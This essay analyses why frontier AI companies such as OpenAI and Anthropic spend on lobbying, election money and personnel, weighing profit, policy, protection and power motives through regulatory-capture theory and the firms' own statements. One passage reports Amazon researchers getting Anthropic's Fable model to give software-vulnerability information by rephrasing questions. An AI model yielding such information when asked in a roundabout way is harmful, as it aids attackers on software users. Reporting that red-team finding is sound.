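# Why frontier AI companies seek influence over government, and how that aim compares with near-term revenue

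## What influence over government means, and why the motive is hard to read

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Governments regulate these companies and buy AI models from them. The companies employ lobbyists and publish proposals for the laws that would govern them, and some of their executives give large sums to election campaigns.

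All of this costs money, and some of it drives away customers. An AI company that spends money or effort on a government may be seeking future profit or something it values for its own sake. The difference matters to a legislator who takes a company's advice on AI law, because advice from a firm protecting its sales calls for a different discount than advice from a firm that would accept lower sales to get the law right.

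Influence over government means the ability to change what a government decides. Spending money is only one way to get it, and an unreliable one. A company can pay for years of lobbying and change nothing, while a chief executive who can reach the president by phone may change a great deal without spending anything.

### The channels

Companies gain influence through at least six channels:

- Lobbying, which is direct argument with legislators and officials. As it moved into health care, Anthropic hired three new lobbying firms, including one that mostly represents health care clients, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*.
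- Election money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* recorded.
- Contracts. A supplier can attach conditions to a sale, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.
- Personnel. Anthropic appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to the trust that helps to govern the company. Former officials bring contacts and credibility, and they know how decisions get made.
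- Technical advice. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Axios that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof" and that people in Congress wanted ideas on subjects as far apart as banking and farm software. The companies that build the models are an obvious place to ask.
- Leaders' access. In September 2025 Trump hosted executives from OpenAI, Meta and other technology firms at a White House dinner.

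The dinner left a photograph. Lobbying and election money leave more of a paper trail, although US law leaves gaps in it.

### The legal vehicles in the United States

Federal law requires lobbyists to register and then file regular reports on their activity and political contributions (GAO, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*). An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they contact covered officials more than once and spend at least 20% of their working time for the employer on lobbying over a three-month period (Inside Political Law, 2025). Small operations are exempt. Guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House sets the threshold at $16,000 of spending a quarter for an organisation with its own lobbyists, and at $3,500 of income for an outside firm.

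Strategic advice falls outside the definition of lobbying if the adviser does not lobby. Bloomberg Government cites TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with a large Washington lobbying firm on its messaging. The firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees do not appear in lobbying disclosures. Reported lobbying spending is therefore the minimum a company spends on persuasion.

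A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates. Super PACs emerged from court decisions in 2010. They may not give money to candidates or parties, and they must report their donors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. They may take money from individuals, corporations and unions, as the Federal Election Commission (FEC) explains in *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. They may not plan their spending with a candidate or campaign, according to the FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*. Federal contractors may not contribute to them, which matters for companies that sell AI to federal agencies and is one reason to look at what their executives give as individuals.

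A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without publicly naming its donors. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor, so the public does not learn who paid the nonprofit. The Congressional Research Service notes more generally that the original source of a contribution does not always become public.

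### What the companies earn

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the gap between them is approximate. Google and Meta differ from both because they built large advertising businesses long before they sold AI models, and they lobby on many issues besides AI.

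Anthropic and OpenAI both had operating losses that quarter. Anthropic's was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. OpenAI's was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company remains far from profitability.

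Investors are paying for later profits that depend on future technology and law. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized revenue from the latest quarter. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock market listing in November, and has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is some thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Near-term revenue, meaning the sales a company can expect within a year or two, cannot justify these amounts.

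### Four things a company might want

A simple formula helps separate the possible motives. It is not an established economic model, and nobody can measure most of its terms.

value = r + s(I)F(I) + mP(I) + wI

I is the company's influence over government, and r is its near-term profit after paying for that influence. F is the profit it would earn later if the state left the business intact, and s is the chance that the state does so. P is how good public policy becomes, in the company's own judgement. The weight m is how much profit the company would give up for a given improvement in policy, and the weight w is how much it would give up for a given increase in influence itself. F, s and P are written as F(I), s(I) and P(I) because each may change with influence.

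Each of the four main views of what the companies want puts the stress on a different part of the formula.

| View | Part of the formula | What influence is for |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | F(I) | Larger profits later, for instance through favourable rules |
| Policy | mP(I) | Better AI policy, with revenue as a way to get a hearing |
| Protection | s(I) | A lower risk that the state bans, seizes or cripples the business |
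| Power | wI | Having a say in government, whatever follows from it |

The protection term covers the risk that the state will close a company, which most software companies do not worry about. But in June 2026 the US government placed an export control on Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, told investors that the government could shut the company down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's own list of risks for investors included possible nationalisation.

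The formula also makes the difference between a goal and a means precise. Influence is a goal in its own right only if w is above zero, in which case the company would pay for a say in government even if that say changed neither its profits nor public policy. If w is zero, influence is a means, though not necessarily to profit. A company with a large m would also give up money for influence, but it would lose interest once it thought good policy was secure. The question "Profit or power?" is therefore too coarse, because it leaves out the company that wants neither for itself and still spends heavily in Washington.

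### Why spending alone does not reveal the motive

Suppose a company buys a little more influence and gives up some near-term profit to do so. The purchase makes sense to the company if

profit given up ≤ s′F + sF′ + mP′ + w

where the prime marks how much each quantity changes with one more unit of influence, and the profit given up is the cost of that unit. The right-hand side has one part for each view: protection (s′F), investment (sF′), policy (mP′) and power (w). An outsider can sometimes estimate the left-hand side from lobbying reports and election filings. The right-hand side is out of sight, and any one of its parts could be large enough to cover the cost by itself.

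The size of F makes the motive even harder to read. If a political campaign raised OpenAI's expected value by one part in ten thousand, it would be worth $125 million at the current valuation. That is close to the almost $130 million that all clients together paid Washington lobbying firms for AI work in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count. Nobody could detect so small an effect, so nobody could refute an executive who called the campaign a sound investment.

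F is also very uncertain. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) decline to predict which companies will profit. They identify four markets for AI (businesses, consumers, governments and the companies' own internal use) but leave open the balance among them. Cheap models that are "good enough" might take much of the market. They also report that some leaders of frontier companies expect AI to push economic growth to 10–20% a year, while economists tend to be more cautious. Because estimates of later profit vary so widely, some credible forecast could justify almost any political expense.

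Other views share this weakness with the investment view. Someone convinced that the companies want power can read every donation as a bid for it, and a sympathetic observer can say that every sale funds the company's mission. Ordinary evidence can't rule out any of these readings because it consists of actions that serve several aims at once.

Cases where the aims conflict provide better evidence. If a company gives up sales to keep its standing with a government, near-term revenue is not what it most wants, though the choice does not show whether it wants the standing for later profit, for safety from the state, for policy or for its own sake. If it gives up both sales and standing to hold to a position on policy, neither the power view nor the protection view explains the choice well. The remaining explanations are a real concern for policy, or a bet that customers and staff will reward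 the stand later.

A company's support for a rule that costs it money can also be evidence of a motive other than profit, but only if the rule leaves the company worse off relative to its competitors. Companies sometimes support a costly rule because it burdens their competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs, and they can come out ahead despite the expense.

Anthropic described such a conflict in its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports the company's warning that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic added that it expected to continue its political advocacy. In the formula's terms, the company accepts some danger to r and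 s.

That seems to be only modest evidence for the policy view, because companies normally list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The advocacy may also help sales. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to be more risk-averse than consumers, so a reputation for caution could appeal to them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible to investors and understated how much it would give up for safety. If Mowshowitz is right, the filing is a poor guide to m in either direction. What Anthropic gives up when the danger becomes real is better evidence than the filing.

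### Whose motive?

People within a company want different things, and the company's actions may be a compromise among them. The formula leaves this out because it gives the whole company one set of weights.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how complicated this can get. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. On most other shareholder matters, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes through a share with no economic rights. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, because they and the employees can together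 overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders, who presumably care most about r and F, have little say over how the company uses its influence.

Investors can also act on their own behalf. Amazon had already invested about $8 billion in Anthropic when its researchers tested Fable. According to press accounts summarised by Fortune (2026), they found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of the model by rephrasing their questions. Amazon took the finding to the White House, and the export control followed. Amazon's staff may simply have been alarmed, but one of Anthropic's largest backers had used its access to the government in a way that hurt Anthropic's product.

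Policy staff also make the motive harder to read, because their job is to win influence and they may come to value it more than the engineers or the finance department do. Some of the money also comes from individuals rather than the companies. The $25 million for MAGA Inc. came from Greg and Anna Brockman, not from OpenAI. An executive's fortune usually rises with the company's, so the gift may have served OpenAI's interests as well, but a private donor can also have political aims of their own.

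## First view: influence is an investment in profit

On the investment view, a frontier AI company lobbies because it expects to earn more later, which is also why it buys chips. Its leaders may sincerely care about safety or national security, but the company chooses which laws to fight for, and how much to spend on them, based on profit. In the formula, influence is worth having because it raises F, the company's later profit.

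The profit may be years away. A company that loses a year of sales over a political dispute may still be investing if it expects a bigger market or weaker competitors in five years.

The case for this view starts with the companies' need for capital. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they earned in the third quarter of 2026, so they depend on investors and computing suppliers. A lab that gave up large profits for better law would find it harder to raise money, and a less scrupulous competitor could rent the same chips. Over time, only labs that behave like profit-maximisers would stay at the frontier, whatever their founders wanted. This applies less to Google and Meta, which can pay for AI out of advertising. It also applies less to Anthropic, whose founders can outvote ordinary shareholders, though they too must keep raising money.

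### Why an industry would want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that companies often wanted regulation. Stigler (1971) analysed regulation as if it were a product that industries demand and politicians supply.

Industries seek influence over government because a state can tax, pay, forbid and compel. Stigler listed four ways for an industry to profit from those powers: cash subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules about competing or complementary products, and fixed prices. An AI company might want, for example, public money for data centres or a licensing system that new developers would struggle to get through.

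The supply of regulation depends on who organises. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. Each company would pay a million dollars to keep the rule, but no consumer will hire a lobbyist over $1, and most will never hear of it. Stigler took this point about small groups from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

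Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks.

This became the theory of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture does not require bribery. An official who relies on companies for technical facts can end up seeing the problem as the companies do.

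Stigler's conclusion was probably too strong. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming among the article's core weaknesses, and the economist Sam Peltzman has proposed a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance but notes that it can still weaken competition. Established drug companies can afford the tests the Food and Drug Administration requires more easily than small innovators can. The cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. The milder version is more useful for thinking about AI because it allows that a law could both protect the public and enrich a large lab.

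### How a costly rule can pay for itself

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) gave the first formal model of how a company can profit from its competitors' higher costs. Suppose a rule makes AI developers review a sample of conversations by hand, and the review costs one lab a cent per customer and its competitor ten cents. The competitor will probably raise its prices or sell less, and the first lab can then raise its own prices or take the customers its competitor loses. As Hviid and Olczak summarise in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, raising a competitor's costs can work better than selling at a loss to drive it out, because the competitor does not have to leave the market and the profit can start at once.

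*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applies the argument to government rules. Under some conditions, even competitors with higher costs gain, because prices rise across the market. A whole industry might then support an expensive rule and pass the cost on to its customers.

An audit is a fixed cost that is about the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it does not change the cost of serving one more. A competitor that can afford the audit therefore has no new reason to raise its prices. The large lab gains only if the cost drives competitors out or stops new ones from starting.

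A hypothetical new rule requires every developer, regardless of size, to spend $20 million a year on testing, auditors and lawyers.

| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the rule | $1 billion | $8 million |
| Cost of complying | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 40% |
| Profit after the rule | $980 million | –$12 million |

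After the small lab closes, the large lab is still $20 million worse off unless it gains sales or can raise prices. Suppose it picks up half of the small lab's sales, or $25 million, and keeps 40 cents of each new dollar as profit. The resulting $10 million covers half the cost of the rule. Two such closures would cover all of it, and five would leave the large lab $30 million ahead. Higher prices could bring in more. If weaker competition lets the large lab charge 1% more without losing customers, it earns another $100 million a year.

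The result depends on who has to comply. If the rule exempts small developers, the large lab pays $20 million and gets nothing back. The rule doesn't help it against another lab of the same size, which can absorb the cost just as easily, and $20 million will hardly deter a newcomer that already has to raise billions to train a frontier model. Raising rivals' costs is therefore a good explanation for supporting rules that reach small developers, but not for supporting rules that bind only the largest labs.

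A company that wants such a rule also needs a respectable reason for it, which often comes from a group with moral motives. The economist Bruce Yandle explained this in 1983 using laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed the legal shops for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

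The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to new state rules, describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It says such alliances need not be cynical, since people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns. Sincere concern about safety is therefore weak evidence against the investment view. A lab's safety researchers may want a law because they fear accidents, while its finance department may approve the lobbying budget because the law will hurt competitors.

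### What lobbying returns

If influence is an investment, it should earn a return. The most quoted estimate of the return on lobbying comes from Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), who studied a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004. The holiday temporarily let US multinationals bring home foreign profits at an effective tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. They added up the tax savings from companies' audited disclosures and compared them with what the companies had spent on lobbying. Companies that had lobbied for the holiday saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent lobbying for it.

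A company cannot use that figure to estimate what its next dollar of lobbying would earn. The study covers a campaign that succeeded, and a fair estimate would also count the ones that failed. If only one such campaign in 20 succeeded, the expected return would be $11 per dollar. Companies that had not lobbied could use the tax holiday too, so any single company might have saved just as much without lobbying. Without the holiday, many companies would have left the money abroad, untaxed, so they did not save the whole difference between the two tax rates.

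Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009) followed many companies over several years, which avoided the problem of studying a single lobbying victory. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year tended to pay a lower effective tax rate in the next. Each extra dollar of lobbying was associated with roughly $6 to $20 in tax savings. But a company may lobby more just when it expects a tax break or moves into a line of business that is taxed more lightly, so some of the savings might have come without the extra lobbying.

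Kang (2016) modelled the lobbying on both sides of energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. Spending changed a proposal's chance of becoming law only slightly, but the sums at stake were so large that the average return was still more than 130%. This is the most relevant of the three estimates to AI, where companies also lobby against each other, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

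The estimates shrink as researchers account for failure and opposition, though this may be partly a coincidence because they cover different policies. The return of $220 per dollar comes from the least careful comparison, so it is a poor basis for predicting the return on AI lobbying, but even a return of 130% would be attractive to most companies.

There is also good evidence that political connections are valuable. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) cites Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), who found that the revenue brought in by lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress falls sharply when their old employer leaves office. Since the lobbyists' skills presumably stay the same, clients must have been paying for the connection. The same source cites Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson (2014), who found that Brazilian companies received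 more government contracts when the candidates they had supported won. An AI company that hires a senator's former aide is therefore buying something with a market price, though it is harder to establish whether the hire raises the company's profits.

Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for AI legislation. Researchers can look up the dollar value of a tax break, but the value of, say, weaker testing requirements depends on how much the tests would have cost and which products they would have delayed.

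### Why companies spend so little

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) pointed out in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that companies spend less on influence than high returns would justify. If a dollar of influence earns several dollars, companies should keep buying it until the return falls to that of their other investments. But campaigns for national office in the 2000 election cost about $3 billion, while the federal government spent close to $2 trillion a year. Corporate political committees typically gave a candidate far less than the law allowed.

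"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that campaign contributions have little effect on policy. It reviews about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the results, contributions either had no significant effect or were associated with less support for the donors' position. Most of the money came from individuals, who seemed to give because they liked taking part in politics, much as people give to charity.

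If AI executives donate for the same reason, the investment view is wrong about their donations. But a theory about millions of small donors may not apply to an executive who gives $25 million. Defenders of the investment view can also explain low spending in other ways.

One explanation is that researchers were measuring the wrong spending. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) notes that companies spend more on lobbying than on campaign contributions, and much strategic advice never appears in any public record. Including this spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it, since even a few billion dollars a year is small next to the federal budget.

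Companies may also leave lobbying to each other. If five equal companies would share the benefit of a law, each gets a fifth of what its own lobbying achieves, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so this problem should be milder, and spending per company higher, than in an industry with thousands of firms.

Chamon and Kaplan (2013) proposed that interest groups gain much of their influence through threats. A group that could plausibly fund a legislator's opponent may never have to, so the contributions researchers can see account for only a small part of its influence. Super PACs make such threats more credible because they can spend without limit. If this is right, a low contribution total is a poor measure of how much influence a group gets from its money.

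A more ordinary explanation is that average returns are high but the return on the next dollar is low. A company's first meeting with a committee chair may prevent an expensive drafting mistake, but its fiftieth probably won't. Heavy spending can also attract hostile press coverage, which lowers the return further.

These explanations make the investment view more plausible but also harder to test, because it can account for both low spending (influence is cheap, or threats are enough) and high spending (the stakes have grown). If the view is right, we would expect the recent surge in AI companies' political spending, but a company that cared mainly about policy would also spend more as AI became more important.

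### What researchers have found about AI companies

Research on capture in AI policy mostly describes how companies gain influence. It says less about whether they profit.

An early and careful example is the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues defined capture strictly, as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and caused by industry influence.

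Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. Experts in only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel. That last result is now out of date, because AI companies and their executives have since put large sums into elections.

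Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. They mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation against competitors. One expert thought AI companies had no need for regulatory barriers against competitors because they had not yet found a successful business. Another said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The first expert's reason no longer holds after Anthropic's $17 billion quarter. The second expert's point about training costs still holds and is consistent with the worked example above.

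So the investment view may rarely need to assume that labs try to raise rivals' costs. A lab can profit from politics just by keeping the cost of regulation low, and the clearest evidence for the view would then be what companies oppose.

Other writers worry more about what companies would do with new laws. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the best-organised groups tend to capture the making of technology law, and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The R Street Institute stresses that public alarm about AI creates demand for quick legislation, and that companies know more about the models than officials do. Both use the danger of capture to argue against new AI laws, whereas the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would leave AI with too little law. The theory of capture can therefore support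 opposite advice, depending on whether one expects companies to get strict rules or weak ones.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that some of the companies' technical tools help them avoid existing law and others help them shape future law. Training on synthetic data, for instance, may let a company claim that privacy rules about personal data do not apply. The paper's main example of shaping future law is safety evaluations, which test what a model can do. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments. They also describe the science as young, a point Anthropic and OpenAI have both used in arguing about how governments should act. Together, the two claims favour self-regulation because they imply that the tests are good enough for companies to rely on but too immature to base a law on.

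This argument shows how safety work could serve profit, but not that companies do the work for that reason. The science of evaluation is young, and an honest researcher could believe both claims. Yew and Judge themselves say that the tools may protect people as advertised.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched 100 news articles for them. The articles came from the periods around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, according to the AI Accountability Lab, where some of the researchers work. They found 249 instances, most often efforts to shape public debate and ways of evading or reinterpreting existing law. The claim they found most often was that regulation stifles innovation.

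The count is weak evidence of how much capture there is, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists write about conflict more than about routine cooperation, and the list includes breaches of copyright or labour law, which Stigler would not have called capture. The count is also better evidence of what companies are accused of than of their motives.

Two studies look more closely at what companies tell the government. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh at Georgetown University, compares companies' requests with the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan included two specific changes to permits that Meta had requested to speed up the building of data centres. It also supported open models, which anyone can download and which only Meta had made a priority. Google, OpenAI and Meta had wanted looser export controls, but the administration chose stronger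 enforcement.

Matches like these are some evidence of influence, but an administration that already disliked regulation may have wanted the same things as the companies. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued about capture in general that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having caused it. The specific permit changes are stronger evidence than the broad agreement on deregulation, because officials were less likely to think of them unprompted.

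In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied a much larger set of documents, 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. Economists now often model lobbying as an exchange of resources and information, as *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) explains, so one might expect companies to win by giving officials large amounts of technical evidence. Tran and colleagues tested this by using AI models to extract every citation from the comments, then comparing the citations of different types of commenter.

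Businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Of all citations to a commenter's own work, 55% came from 38 commenters, but these included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

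This counts against only one version of the investment view. The business group included companies of every kind, so the result may not hold for the frontier labs. A lab's most valuable information is often about its own unreleased models, which it can describe to an official without citing anything. Public comments may also be a poor investment. Tran and colleagues cite Love (2026), who studied 854 federal rules and found that agencies changed nothing binding in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. A company might sensibly save its best arguments for private meetings.

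### How the view could be wrong

Critics object that the investment view can explain anything after the fact. Its proponents can say that a company opposes a rule to avoid costs, or supports one to burden competitors or head off something worse. Even a company that loses money on principle might be building a reputation that will bring in customers later. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, makes the argument about heading off something worse in the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*. She observes that OpenAI's calls for regulation came with qualifiers, such as capability thresholds that excluded everything it was already selling.

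Defenders of the view reply that it does rule things out, because it predicts which rules a company will support. They expect a company to support a rule that costs its competitors more, displaces a stricter rule, or requires what the company already does. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want to write their current practices into law so that competitors have to match them. An analyst can check these conditions by reading a bill and estimating who would pay, before any company takes a position.

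That is a good reply about costs but a weaker one about reputation, because almost any sacrifice might improve a company's reputation with someone. To keep the view testable, its defenders have to say in advance which customers or employees would reward the sacrifice and roughly how much those people are worth to the company.

This view would be hard to defend if a company backed a binding rule that cost it more than its competitors, when nothing stricter was likely to pass, and kept backing it after losing business as a result. The cost would have to be large, since a lab with $10 billion in revenue can spend $20 million on a rule just for good press. Internal forecasts would be the best evidence, for instance if a lawsuit revealed that executives had expected a position to lower the company's long-run profits and had chosen it anyway. An unprofitable outcome is weaker evidence, because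 ordinary investments fail too.

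## Second view: revenue is the means, and better AI policy is the goal

On the policy view, a safety-minded AI company earns money to train the most capable models, and it trains them partly to influence how other labs behave and what governments require. It needs profit roughly as a university needs tuition fees. In the formula, m is large, so the company would give up a good deal of profit for better policy if it had to choose.

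The view fits Anthropic and OpenAI best, because both have committed in writing to a public purpose. Google did something similar when it put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the motto had no legal force, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

### The companies' own case

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest statement of the argument. The company's founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within a decade. They also thought nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably. They wanted to study the problem on the largest models because some dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods do not work on small models. They expected that if large models were dangerous, only work on large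 models could prove it.

Anthropic expected its role in policy to depend on how hard AI safety proved to be. If safety proved unsolvable, the company's role would be to show this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. If safety proved easy, the company might put more effort into helping policymakers with AI's wider effects, such as shifts in power between countries. It expected its main contribution to be technical only in the cases between these two.

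The argument depends on the assumption that other companies will build powerful AI anyway. Anthropic has called its strategy a "calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to less careful developers (quoted by kouteiheika, a hostile commenter on the forum Hacker News). The bet looks worse if Anthropic's own models lead competitors to move faster, a danger the company acknowledged in 2023.

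A lab can also change its competitors' behaviour without any law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a safety practice, customers and recruits come to expect it, and other labs copy it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's theory, but governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so the other labs might have written them anyway.

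Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that Anthropic had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how it would deal with governments. Anthropic (2026) later partly answered the question about governments when it announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. It wrote that it did not "want to sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. It thought time to get policy right was running out, and that most of the political money was going to opponents of safeguards.

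The company listed four aims that it shared with the group:

- transparency about how frontier developers manage risks
- a federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also wanted transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Because this would exempt small developers, a desire to raise rivals' costs doesn't explain this part of the list well. In July, when Anthropic (2026) announced a second donation, it wrote that transparency was no longer enough. It now wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose fines, and slow or block the release of a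 model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI made a similar argument in its 2018 Charter, five years before Anthropic's essay. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It said that its primary duty was to humanity and that it expected to need substantial resources. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI added in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

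OpenAI's recent reasons for political work are more modest. It describes its lobbying as a way to give policymakers insight into AI. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape AI's future, and that companies building it have a responsibility to be open about their positions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Until Congress acts, OpenAI plans to support state bills.

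OpenAI has also dropped some of its older language. The principles that Sam Altman, its chief executive, published in April 2026 no longer include the promise to stop competing, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. These changes are weak evidence that OpenAI's motives have changed, but outsiders have lost a commitment that specified in advance when the company would give up the race and the revenue that went with it.

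### The chain from revenue to policy

The argument has five links:

revenue → compute → frontier models → credibility and information → influence → better policy

To see what an extra dollar of sales does for policy, we can multiply the strength of each link:

policy gain per dollar = a × b × c × d × P′

Here a is the compute that the dollar buys, b is how much that compute improves the models, and c is the credibility and information that better models bring. d is the influence that follows from these, and P′, as before, is how much policy improves with a little more influence. Nobody can estimate these terms reliably, but because they are multiplied together, the dollar does little to improve policy if any one of them is near zero.

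Revenue pays for compute, although investors can pay for it too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its October filing and still had $131 billion of it. That would cover less than a sixth of its spending commitments. Investors also supply money because they expect sales. A lab could probably stay at the frontier for a year or two on investors' money alone, but not for a decade.

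The link from compute to better models has the most evidence. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the compute used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. It attributed the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, mostly to a 250-fold increase in compute.

Frontier models also give a company information that nobody else has. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic could tell officials that this had happened and offer them the list, while someone without such a model could have said only that it might happen soon.

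A lab's business can both help and hurt its credibility with officials. A lab that asks for mandatory testing will have to pay for the tests, which makes its request more believable than the same request from a campaign group. If it already runs such tests and still makes money, its competitors will also find it hard to call them unaffordable. But officials know that the lab has a business to protect, and may discount what it says about competitors or export rules. A lab that gains a reputation for exaggerating dangers to sell its products could have less influence than a university department.

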